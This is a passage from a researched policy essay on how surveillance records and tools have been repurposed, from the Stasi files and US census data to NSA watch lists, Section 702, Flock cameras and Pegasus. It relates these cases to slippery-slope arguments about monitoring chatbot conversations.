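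Fear of the databases also did harm. A year after the takeover, tens of thousands of people were still in hiding, afraid that digital records would give them away, according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*. Some Afghans had expected such records to be used against them. Five of the judges had concealed their profession when they applied for identity cards, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer. These lies offered little protection against a payroll, which has to record a person's real job.

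The Taliban also needed people to run the systems. They detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems to force the company to keep working, but it refused. An army veteran quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, thought allies in the region might help the Taliban read the captured devices.

### The Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, collected records of letters, calls and conversations to protect the ruling party. In December 1989, weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, citizens who suspected that officers were destroying these records began occupying Stasi offices. They entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. By then, the staff had torn up enough paper to fill about 16,000 sacks.

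The new rulers inherited more than 100 kilometres of Stasi files, and people disagreed about what to do with them. Some politicians feared revenge and wanted to seal or destroy the files. In September 1990 activists occupied part of the Stasi headquarters again and went on hunger strike over plans to move the files to West Germany. Parliament settled the question with the Stasi Records Act of December 1991, which created a separate agency to look after the files.

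Under the act, people can read their own files, with other victims' personal details blacked out, and can learn which informers reported on them. The police may use information about victims only for limited purposes, such as investigating crimes by the old regime and certain very serious offences. Intelligence services generally may not use it. Courts also enforced the limits for the former chancellor Helmut Kohl, who won a ruling that restricted the release of files on him, including records of tapped calls.

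Public employers still used the files to check whether their staff had worked for the Stasi, and many people lost their jobs. This new use was approved by open vote and aimed mainly at those who had done the spying.

Historians know the reasons for this outcome unusually well because the debates were public. Protesters controlled the Stasi's buildings early, and a working democracy with independent courts took over the state. The activists still wanted more protection than laws alone, so in February 1990 they and the other parties to the transition talks agreed to destroy the Stasi's computer tapes of personal data, partly because a new secret service could have searched those most easily.

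### Identity records and records of speech

Most of the records that new rulers used against people were about identity. The Dutch register and Rwandan cards showed which group people belonged to, and the Afghan payrolls showed whom they had worked for. The Berlin lists recorded private conduct. Only the Soviet and East German systems collected speech on a large scale, and both served a dictatorship from the start. No democracy in these cases collected private speech for safety and then lost the records to a repressive government.

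Identity records are quick to use: a militiaman at a roadblock can read the word "Tutsi" on an identity card in a second. An old archive of conversations takes far longer to read, although language models could make it nearly as easy to search as a card index. It would still be a less reliable way to identify opponents than identity records are to identify an ethnic group, because registered ancestry does not change, while someone who criticised the government five years ago may have changed their mind. This would give people little protection if the new rulers wanted to punish past opinions.

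The cases also can't show how often inherited records lead to abuse, because historians understandably study the registers that killers used much more than the many that nobody misused.

The Berlin lists are the closest parallel to the monitoring of chatbots. Police under an elected government kept sensitive information about people's private lives, partly to protect those people, and it became far more dangerous when the government and the law changed. A chatbot company may hold similar information without looking for it, because its users discuss their religion, health and politics. A man who asks a chatbot how to tell his parents he is gay tells the company something that the Berlin police needed detectives or informants to discover.

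## When have elected governments put security tools to other uses?

Elected governments have also repurposed surveillance tools, without a coup or occupation. Some turned them on protesters, journalists and political opponents. Others used them to solve murders or catch people dumping rubbish, uses that many citizens would accept. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, where courts, congressional committees and public-records laws bring out documents that stay secret elsewhere. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show that the United States abuses such tools more than other democracies do.

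### Census records and Japanese Americans

US law barred the Census Bureau from revealing data about identifiable people. In March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended that protection, and the Bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The Bureau then gave officials block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans in seven states while the government was sending them to internment camps. Kenneth Prewitt, who later directed the Bureau, told LAist that the counts contained no names but showed which blocks to search.

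The Bureau also handed over some names. In August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for the names of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, because the Secret Service was investigating a threat to President Roosevelt. The threat was a remark by a man already in hospital with schizophrenia. The Bureau sent 76 names within seven days, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. Historians don't know whether the Secret Service watched any of these people.

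In both cases another agency gained access to existing records, which the 1942 act allowed. But according to Fordham University, the Bureau had collected the answers under a pledge of confidentiality, which Congress later overrode. Congress restored the protection in 1947.

The release of names took much longer to come to light. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, told a federal commission that since the 1960 census the Bureau had advertised its reliability by citing a 1942 refusal to give names to the War Department. The refusal may have been genuine, since the known list went to a different department a year later. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found the 1943 memos in Commerce Department files and presented them in 2007. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Prewitt, who had apologised in 2000 for the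 release of the neighbourhood data, found the new evidence convincing.

### The NSA's telegrams and watch list

In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the US intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how the government obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three American telegraph companies between August 1945 and May 1975. The Army began the programme, Operation Shamrock, and the NSA later took it over. It was originally meant to collect the encrypted telegrams of certain foreign targets, but two of the companies gave the agency access to nearly all the international telegrams they carried, including Americans' private ones. In the programme's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month.

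The companies' lawyers had advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. The companies went ahead after the government assured them that the president and attorney general approved. In 1949 officials renewed the assurance but warned that it could not bind future administrations, and the committee found no sign that the companies asked again.

The NSA used a watch list of words and names to pick out messages. In the early 1960s, most Americans on the list were there in connection with travel to Cuba or threats to the president. In October 1967, an Army general asked the agency for evidence that foreign governments were controlling American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later called the request "unprecedented". Over the next six years, about 1,200 American names appeared on the resulting list, and the FBI supplied roughly 950 of them. From 1969, the agency ran this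 work under the codename Minaret, stamped the reports top secret and left its own name off them.

The agency sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. It had destroyed the earlier ones. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them.

Shamrock and Minaret are the closest precedent for repurposing the monitoring of private speech. A democracy collected messages for national security, then used the same collection to pick out its critics. The NSA widened its search by adding names to a list and gave the results to other agencies. With one exception, it took the messages from links it was already monitoring, so it needed almost no new equipment.

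Security tools have also been used against ordinary crime. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals arranged from public phone booths in New York, but decided it could not legally tap the booths. It asked the NSA to monitor the international lines instead, which gave the agency access to calls between South America and cities all over the United States. The bureau also supplied the names of 450 Americans, and the NSA sent out about 1,900 reports on drug traffickers. The CIA, which had been helping, pulled out after deciding that this was police work. The bureau had used an intelligence agency to get around a limit on the police, and had exposed far more callers than a few taps would have, though few people would object to its aim of catching drug traffickers.

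No court ruled on the watch lists. Justice Department officials first learned of them in 1973, while checking for electronic surveillance that might affect a criminal prosecution. In October the attorney general told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality", and they ended that year.

The public found out two years later, partly by luck. L. Britt Snider, one of the committee's investigators, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he and a colleague spent weeks getting nowhere. The worst abuses retired NSA staff could tell them about were unfair parking spaces and fraudulent timesheets. In May 1975 the committee received a CIA compilation of its past misdeeds, which happened to mention an office in New York for copying telegrams and a request to monitor antiwar activists. An NSA briefer told Snider that in practice nobody looked at Americans' telegrams, but the agency's former deputy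 director, Louis Tordella, admitted that in a few cases it had used Americans' names to select telegrams. Telegraph company executives testified that they had assumed the agency wanted only foreign intelligence.

Some later accounts named people who were not on the list. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* corrects the NSA's official history, which wrongly included Senator Howard Baker and the journalists Art Buchwald and Tom Wicker. Their names were in a separate set of files that covered about 73,000 other people.

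### COINTELPRO

The Church Committee also investigated the FBI's COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes that ran from 1956 to 1971. The FBI began by disrupting the Communist Party and moved on to the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and the student left. Agents forged letters, spread rumours and tried to break up marriages and get people fired.

The FBI's wiretapping of Martin Luther King began as a security measure and led to an attempt to blackmail him. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on King's phones because the FBI alleged that one of his advisers was a secret communist. The FBI then hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and collected material on his private life. In November 1964 it mailed him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he read as an invitation to kill himself. Kennedy's approval of the taps followed the practice of the time,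 but no law allowed the FBI to blackmail King.

In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole files and sent them to newspapers. The FBI closed the programmes within weeks. In 1976 the attorney general issued rules limiting domestic investigations, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required a special court's approval for foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country. An assassin had killed King in 1968, before either reform.

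### Searching foreign-intelligence data for Americans

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA. It let the intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and texts of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The data includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI could search the data for an American's name or email address if it had a specific reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

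In April 2022 the court that supervises this surveillance found that the FBI had broken that rule more than 278,000 times. The total is for searches, not people, and the FBI ran some of the searches in large batches. Those affected included crime victims, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). According to The Record, one search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate who ran against a sitting member and lost. The analyst believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department lawyers found enough evidence of that for only eight of the search terms.

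The FBI unlawfully searched messages that other agencies had collected for a different purpose. Nobody has shown that a politician ordered these searches or that the FBI used the results to punish anyone. The targets came from opposing political camps, which fits the FBI's explanation that its staff had misunderstood the rules. That may not reassure a protester whose messages an agent has read, and an official with worse intentions could use the same access.

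The violations became known because the court reviews the programme every year and the law requires the government to publish the court's significant opinions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a censored version of the opinion 13 months after the judge signed it, in its notice *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

The correction was only partial. *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) describes new rules that required staff to write down case-specific reasons for a search. The FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches unless staff asked for it, which roughly halved the number of searches. The court threatened to cut the number of FBI staff with access if the violations continued.

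Congress wrote many of these rules into law in April 2024. That August, Justice Department overseers discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search the data without recording reasons, getting approval or being counted. The department reported that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. But *FISA Section 702* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports of a still-secret court opinion that found the FBI, NSA and CIA were using similar tools. Any official count of searches for those years is therefore incomplete.

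Goitein (2026), who works at the same institute, testified that from 2018 to 2024 the FBI had to get a warrant before opening Section 702 data in some criminal investigations, but never did. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that a federal trial court held in that case that the Constitution requires a warrant for searches using Americans' names or other identifiers. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, though Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that surveillance under existing court approvals could continue until they expire.

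### Licence-plate cameras, protests and immigration

American police use cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate, time and place. Towns usually buy them to find stolen cars and wanted people. The largest supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 100,000 cameras in the country, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. Departments can share their data with one another, so an officer in Texas can search thousands of other networks at once.

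The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025 through public-records requests. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers have to enter a reason, and they often entered only "protest". Police in Tempe, Arizona, searched for any red vehicle within a certain time around a "No Kings" march against the Trump administration. Three agencies tracked an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience.

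Some of these searches concerned real crimes, and a few protected the protesters. For example, an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to harm people at a demonstration. Even 600 protest searches would be only one in 20,000 of the total, but the true number is probably higher, because about a fifth of the searches EFF reviewed had vague reasons such as "investigation". 404 Media also reports that Flock showed police how to monitor the No Kings protests in a webinar, so the company promoted at least some of this use.

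Immigration searches are a clearer case of another agency gaining access. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, writes that in May 2025 the public learned local officers were running nationwide searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). More than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and Giaritelli (2026), in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool*, reports that their help can include sharing Flock data. The Border Patrol also had direct access in the first half of 2025, during a trial that Flock later paused.

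Flock says it has no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, but that does little to limit the searches as long as a local officer can run one as a favour. Flock also restricts searches whose stated reason is immigration, but an ACLU official said officers had entered "hehehe" and "LOL" instead (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). The article appeared in late November 2026, a year and a half after the searches became public.

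California and Illinois restrict this sharing, but many states have no such rule. Most corrections have been local. *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026) reports that the New York cities of Auburn and Ithaca voted to cut ties with Flock. EFF says its research prompted state and federal investigations. A town that cancels its contract stops adding data to the network, but other towns' cameras can still record its residents.

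### Tax and health records

In 2025 the Trump administration began using tax and health records to find people to deport. Congress had tightened the secrecy rules for tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon's staff tried to use them against his opponents. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax and told them their details were confidential. In April 2025 it signed an agreement to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

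To justify sharing taxpayer information with ICE, the government relied on a law that lets the IRS give investigators some information for criminal cases. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing as probably unlawful. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, because ICE had not supplied a proper address for each person, which the statute requires. That same month, in a separate case, a federal appeals court read the statute more favourably to the government and refused to block the sharing, which left the legal position unsettled.

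In June 2025, the US federal health agency gave immigration officials data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Associated Press revealed the transfer, and 20 states sued. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of the data. In December, he allowed ICE to receive basic details about people in the country unlawfully, such as addresses and dates of birth, but not their medical information.

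Another agency gained access in both cases, but the change of government mattered too. Through an ordinary election, a new administration inherited files that people had helped to fill under its predecessors' assurances. The targets were not dissidents, and most were not suspected of ordinary crimes. Many voters want the government to enforce immigration law and see no reason why one department should hide an address from another. But the assurances encouraged people to pay tax and see a doctor, and people who no longer believe them may stop doing both.

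### Pegasus in Poland and Hungary

Pegasus is phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells the program to governments for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought it in 2017, using money from a fund meant partly for crime victims.

In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times between April and October 2019, when he was running the main opposition party's parliamentary election campaign. State television had broadcast altered versions of text messages taken from his phone. The researchers also found traces of Pegasus on the phones of a lawyer for opposition politicians and a prosecutor who had clashed with the government.

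The governing party lost power after the election of October 2023. The new justice minister told parliament in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been genuine criminal suspects, so the number does not measure political abuse. Courts had approved most of the surveillance, apparently without knowing how powerful the tool was. Parliament opened an inquiry, and prosecutors charged a former deputy justice minister over the money used to buy Pegasus.

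In July 2021 an international group of journalists reported that a leaked list of possible targets of Pegasus spyware included more than 300 Hungarian phone numbers. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone, but forensic tests confirmed infections on the phones of Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó, reporters at the investigative site Direkt36. A senior politician in the governing party later acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus.

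Hungarian law let the justice minister approve national-security surveillance without a judge. The European Court of Human Rights had condemned that arrangement in 2016, but in January 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority concluded that the surveillance it had examined was lawful. Agencies in Hungary and Poland apparently targeted journalists or the opposition with a tool meant for investigating serious crime. Poland began to correct this only after voters removed the government responsible.

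### British councils and petty offences

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. The University of Bristol teaching page *Technology and "Mission Creep"* cites a 2009 survey that found councils widely using the Act against littering, illegal rubbish dumping and dog fouling. In 2008 officials in Poole spent about three weeks following a family to check whether they lived in a popular school's catchment area.

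Much of what the councils did was lawful, although newspapers called it a misuse of anti-terror laws. The act allowed surveillance to prevent or detect any crime or disorder, including terrorism. In Poole's case, however, a tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance of the family had been unlawful.

Parliament then narrowed the powers. Since November 2012 councils have needed a magistrate's approval, and in general can use this kind of surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison. No dissidents were involved, and the people who objected were mainly ordinary voters, which may help to explain why the reform succeeded.

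### Contact-tracing data and the police

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments asked people to record their movements or contacts so that health officials could warn them of infections. Singapore promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only for this purpose. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure law and had done so in one murder investigation. By then, almost four-fifths of residents were using the system.

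Police access to the data was lawful but broke the government's promise, and the government admitted its mistake. A month later parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape. In early 2023 the government closed the system and deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

German law allowed check-in data to be used only for tracing infections. But after a man died from a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the police got the local health office to obtain data from Luca, a private check-in app, and contacted 21 possible witnesses. The press reported this in January 2022, and prosecutors apologised. The German states dropped the app within months. In Western Australia, police investigating the murder of a biker-gang leader obtained the check-in data of 2,439 drag-racing fans, according to an Associated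 Press investigation summarised by the Tenth Amendment Center, a US group that opposes federal power. The state's parliament banned police access to check-in data in 2021.

All three police forces were investigating deaths, which many people would consider a good reason to read check-in records. The harm was mainly to public health, because people who expect the police to read those records may stop checking in.

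In a more political case, Israel's security agency texted hundreds of people near the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem in 2021, telling them it had spotted them taking part in violence. Many of them only lived or worked in the area. The agency had tracked phones for counter-terrorism long before Covid-19, so the threatening texts were closer to the system's original purpose than its health use was. The Tenth Amendment Center instead presents the case as a pandemic tool turned on protesters.

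Several governments kept their word on contact-tracing data. Australia made it a crime to use data from its national app, COVIDSafe, for other purposes, and retired the app in 2022. Britain closed the app for England and Wales in April 2023, and Germany put its official app, which was separate from Luca, into sleep mode that June. The British and German apps stored lists of contacts on people's own phones, so the authorities held little data that the police could have requested.

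### How long the new uses stayed hidden

The time between a new use and its disclosure varies enormously.

| New use | Main targets | First known case | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from the US census | Japanese Americans | 1943 | 2007 | 64 years |
| COINTELPRO | Political groups | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years |
| NSA watch list on protest groups | Dissidents | 1967 | 1975 | 8 years |
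| FBI searches about the Floyd protests | People arrested at protests | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |
| Pegasus in Poland | Opposition politician | 2019 | 2021 | Over 2 years |
| Plate searches about protests | Protesters and some suspects | 2025 | 2025 | Under a year |
| TraceTogether | Murder suspect | 2020 | 2021 | Under a year |
| Luca | Witnesses to a death | 2021 | 2022 | About 2 months |

Delays in recent years look shorter partly because a programme that began in 2020 and will stay secret for 30 years cannot be in the table yet. The table also omits hackers who break into surveillance systems, although they have taken over phone companies' wiretapping equipment more than once.

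Uses against ordinary crime became public quickly, probably because officials saw less reason to hide them and detectives had to contact witnesses. Among the uses against dissent, the license plate searches became public fastest because each one left a log entry that outsiders could demand under public-records law. The Section 702 searches also left records, and a judge read about them every year. The FBI's filtering tool removed those records, so nobody can now say whose messages FBI staff looked up with it.

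## Why are surveillance tools repurposed, and how strong is the slippery-slope argument?

Critics who expect threat detection in chatbots to spread to political speech are making a slippery-slope argument that an acceptable first step makes an unacceptable later one more likely. Judging this argument requires knowing how the first step could do that and how often it does.

### What function creep means

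The American sociologist Gary Marx used the phrase "surveillance creep" to describe how monitoring tools that officials introduce for one limited purpose gradually come to serve others. Police DNA databases are a standard example. Denmark's database expanded to include people charged with any offence that carries 18 months in prison or more, and police forces elsewhere in the European Union can order searches of it.

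"Function creep" is the broader term. Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used it as a criticism, yet nobody had analysed it. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. That is, the change looks like more of the same but alters what the system is for, so people should have had a chance to debate it. Those who allege function creep are partly demanding that debate.

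By this definition, the companies that share a database of terrorist content came close to function creep when they added attackers' manifestos, because the change looked like a few more files but brought in political texts. The Singapore police broke a promise when they used contact-tracing data in a murder inquiry, but this fits the definition less well because the new use was obviously different from disease control.

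An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that definitions like Koops's wrongly treat function creep as an exception. Engineers build algorithmic systems so that they can take on new functions, and on this view anyone who holds data should expect someone to find another use for it. The argument is persuasive for language models, whose operators can change what the model looks for by rewriting an instruction. But it does not establish how often a company or government will do so.

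### How one step makes the next likelier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will take decision B, which you oppose. A clear line between A and B doesn't help much, because other people vote too, and they may prefer to draw the line on the far side of B.

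The simplest mechanism is cost. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and three-fifths want cameras with both. Thirty per cent of the last two groups will vote no if the government still has to buy the cameras.

| What voters want in principle | Share of voters | Vote to install plain cameras | Vote to add face recognition later |
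|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% |

A proposal for the full system would have failed at the start, with 42 per cent of the vote. The voters who wanted plain cameras helped to install them, which made the system they opposed possible, though nobody had changed their mind.

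A first step can also give a government information, experience or legal powers it lacked. Gun registration, for example, gives the police a list of addresses and perhaps legal grounds to search them. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh acknowledges nobody can be sure the registers helped cause it.

A company that monitors chats for threats already has classifiers, reviewers and an established process for reporting people to the police, so monitoring other speech would cost it less. In the camera example, though, most voters had wanted the wider system all along, whereas few voters in a democracy would openly support reporting people who mock the president. Cost matters more when a few officials can decide in private, as they did at the NSA in 1967, because the expense and trouble of building a new system may be the main thing stopping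 them.

People may also feel bound to make a rule work once they have it. In another of Volokh's examples, a country is deciding whether to ban marijuana, and any change needs 55 per cent of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50 per cent, but a laxly enforced one gets 60 and passes. Once the lax ban is in place, strict enforcement also gets 60 per cent, because a fifth of voters never wanted a ban but would rather see it strictly enforced than see people flout it.

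Something similar may have happened with chatbots in Canada. If OpenAI had never scanned its users' chats, ministers could hardly have asked why it didn't tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But its staff had seen the warning signs, so their silence became a scandal, and the government now wants official guidelines on when companies should notify the police.

A first step can also change attitudes, since many people take existing law as a guide to what is right. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly as a way to "desensitize the public". Courts can strengthen this effect. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law bases its thresholds on social norms, which can shift as people get used to being watched. If people get used to doorbell cameras and smart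 glasses, the law protects them less against later forms of surveillance.

Other changes are too small for anyone to fight. Voters are busy, and objecting to a minor measure can look petty or extreme. Volokh, in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, recalls the libertarian parable of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. Campaigners can organise against a new law, but not against an edit to a classifier's instructions that nobody outside the company has seen.

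A first step does not always lead to a second. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want plain ones and 30 per cent want face recognition, and that the first and last groups both rank plain cameras second. The middle group can install cameras with votes from those who want face recognition, then block face recognition with votes from those who want no cameras. Volokh also points out that fear of slippery slopes may lead people to reject a good measure only because they distrust what might follow. A firm constitutional barrier against the later measure can therefore help the first one to pass.

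### Swedish surveillance law since the 1970s

Several of these mechanisms have been at work in Sweden's surveillance laws over decades. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces them in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), distinguishing between the widening of a law's purposes, changes in technology, and the removal of safeguards.

In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping, with a court order, of suspected members of foreign terrorist organisations whom it could not safely deport. This usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee decided that extending the power to other people was "out of the question". The limit held until 2007. By then terrorists had attacked New York, London and Madrid, and a new law allowed preventive surveillance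 of anyone the security service had particular reason to think would commit terrorism or certain other serious crimes. The government defended the new law by citing the old one as a precedent, though earlier committees had accepted the old one only because it was so narrow.

This is decent evidence for the slippery-slope argument, but also evidence that a country can keep a limit in place for a long time. The limit survived the assassination of a prime minister and gave way only after attacks abroad had changed what governments across the West thought acceptable.

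A surveillance power can also grow while the law's wording stays the same. In the 1960s, phone metadata showed which numbers someone had dialled from a landline. Mobile phones turned it into a minute-by-minute record of where people went, but Swedish legislators kept describing it as much less sensitive than content, repeating earlier assessments almost word for word. Many legislators wrote their laws on stored messages when no agency had enough staff to read them all, and AI could expand those powers in the same way.

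Removing safeguards attracts the least attention. When Sweden let its signals-intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables in 2008, a public outcry forced the government to bar the police and the security service from directing the work. In 2013 the police and the security service were allowed to direct it, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation. The government later found this impractical, because the agency would have had to stop reporting on a planned attack as soon as detectives opened a case. In 2019 it replaced the condition with a rule against using the intelligence in criminal investigations. Both changes had sensible reasons, and few people outside the field would have noticed them.

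### Six AI systems compared

Sweden is a single, stable democracy. Sania and colleagues traced the six AI systems they studied through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule, such as greater capacity for coercion, weaker accountability and intimidating people before they act. They used public material, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

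| System | Where officials use or used it | Official purpose | A feature that could enable repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock licence-plate cameras | United States | Solving crime | Users give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identifying suspects | Police have wide discretion and little regulation |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Software wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
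| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli military | Identifying militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying security threats | Police combine everyday records with arbitrary signs of guilt, such as emotions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police use it to find protesters |

Sfera is the clearest case of repurposing. Moscow introduced it as a convenient way to pay, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also described arrests before large holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. Decisions about whom to detain need not be sophisticated. The Xinjiang platform's cameras use advanced image recognition, but simple rules determined whom the police detained.

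Sania and colleagues found such features in democracies and autocracies alike, but they compared only the features, not their scale or effects. An American officer who types "investigation" into a search form and a Russian officer who arrests a protester before a holiday both illustrate weak control over users, but the consequences for the people searched are very different. The type of regime could still greatly affect those consequences.

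The researchers also looked only for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. SlimmeCheck suggests what some restraining features might be. Amsterdam piloted the system, disclosed the results and let outsiders evaluate it. Officials then found that it performed worse than their existing method and shut it down. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four systems are still expanding.

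### What a fair count would include

SlimmeCheck is an unusual case in a study of repression because somebody stopped it. Historians also have little reason to write about a register that clerks used to pay pensions for fifty years without incident. Ten scandals would be a high rate among 20 systems but a low one among 2,000, and nobody has counted the systems, so we don't know how common such scandals are.

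A fair count of how often surveillance tools are repurposed would select tools by how they began and then follow all of them. Contact-tracing systems are a promising group because many governments launched them within months of each other for the same declared purpose. Police obtained data from three of the six apps and check-in systems described earlier. That is not an estimate of the true rate, since journalists covered those three because police had used them. A proper study would list every country's system, including the dozens that never made the news.

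Researchers would also have to count years of use, because a register that has run for 80 years has had more chances to go wrong than an app that lasted two. They would need to count murder inquiries separately from the harassment of dissidents, since most people welcome the first use and fear the second. They would still miss hidden cases. The US Census Bureau's 1943 release of names did not become public until 2007, so anyone who checked in 1990 would have found no release.

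The famous cases can't show how often surveillance tools are repurposed, but that doesn't mean repurposing is rare. The slippery-slope argument could still be strong if repurposing were rare but the few failures were as bad as the genocides that identity records aided.

### A small yearly risk over thirty years

Without a measured rate, one can still calculate what different assumptions imply. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a government willing to abuse a monitoring system, and that the years are independent. The chance of avoiding such a government for 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the chance of getting at least one is about 45 per cent. For a yearly chance *r* over *n* years, the formula is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

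| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the figure in the first column. Someone in a long-established democracy could argue for 0.1 per cent, and someone whose parents lived under a dictatorship could argue for 5 per cent.

In reality, abusive years are not independent, because bad governments tend to stay in power. If a country spends 2 per cent of its years under an abusive government, and such a government lasts five years on average, the chance of meeting one within 30 years falls to about 13 per cent. The expected number of abusive years is still 0.6 out of 30, but they come in one long spell instead of being scattered.

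Differences between countries also lower the figure. If half of all countries have a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent and the other half 3.8 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent. Over 30 years, though, the risk is about 6 per cent in the safer half and 69 per cent in the other, an average of 37 per cent. A figure of 45 per cent could therefore describe the typical risk and still be far too high or far too low for nearly every country.

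All of these figures give the chance that a government willing to repurpose the monitoring system comes to power, not the chance that the system makes things worse. Such a government might build the tool anyway, in which case the existing system gives it only a head start. If it stays in power for five years and would need three to build an equivalent, it gains three years of use. If it could buy one in six months, it gains half a year. The gain is greatest for stored conversations, which no later government could recreate.

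The benefits of surveillance add up over time, as does the risk that its tools will be repurposed. A system that prevents one killing a year prevents 30 over 30 years. It is unfair to compare decades of accumulated risk with a single year of benefit.

### Bostrom's case for extensive surveillance

Some dangers might be great enough to justify even a 45 per cent risk of abuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far been lucky enough not to draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce such a technology, which will probably devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at controlling both individuals and states.

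One of Bostrom's examples is a nuclear weapon that anybody could make from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use one whatever the punishment, in which case the state would have to catch every one of them beforehand.

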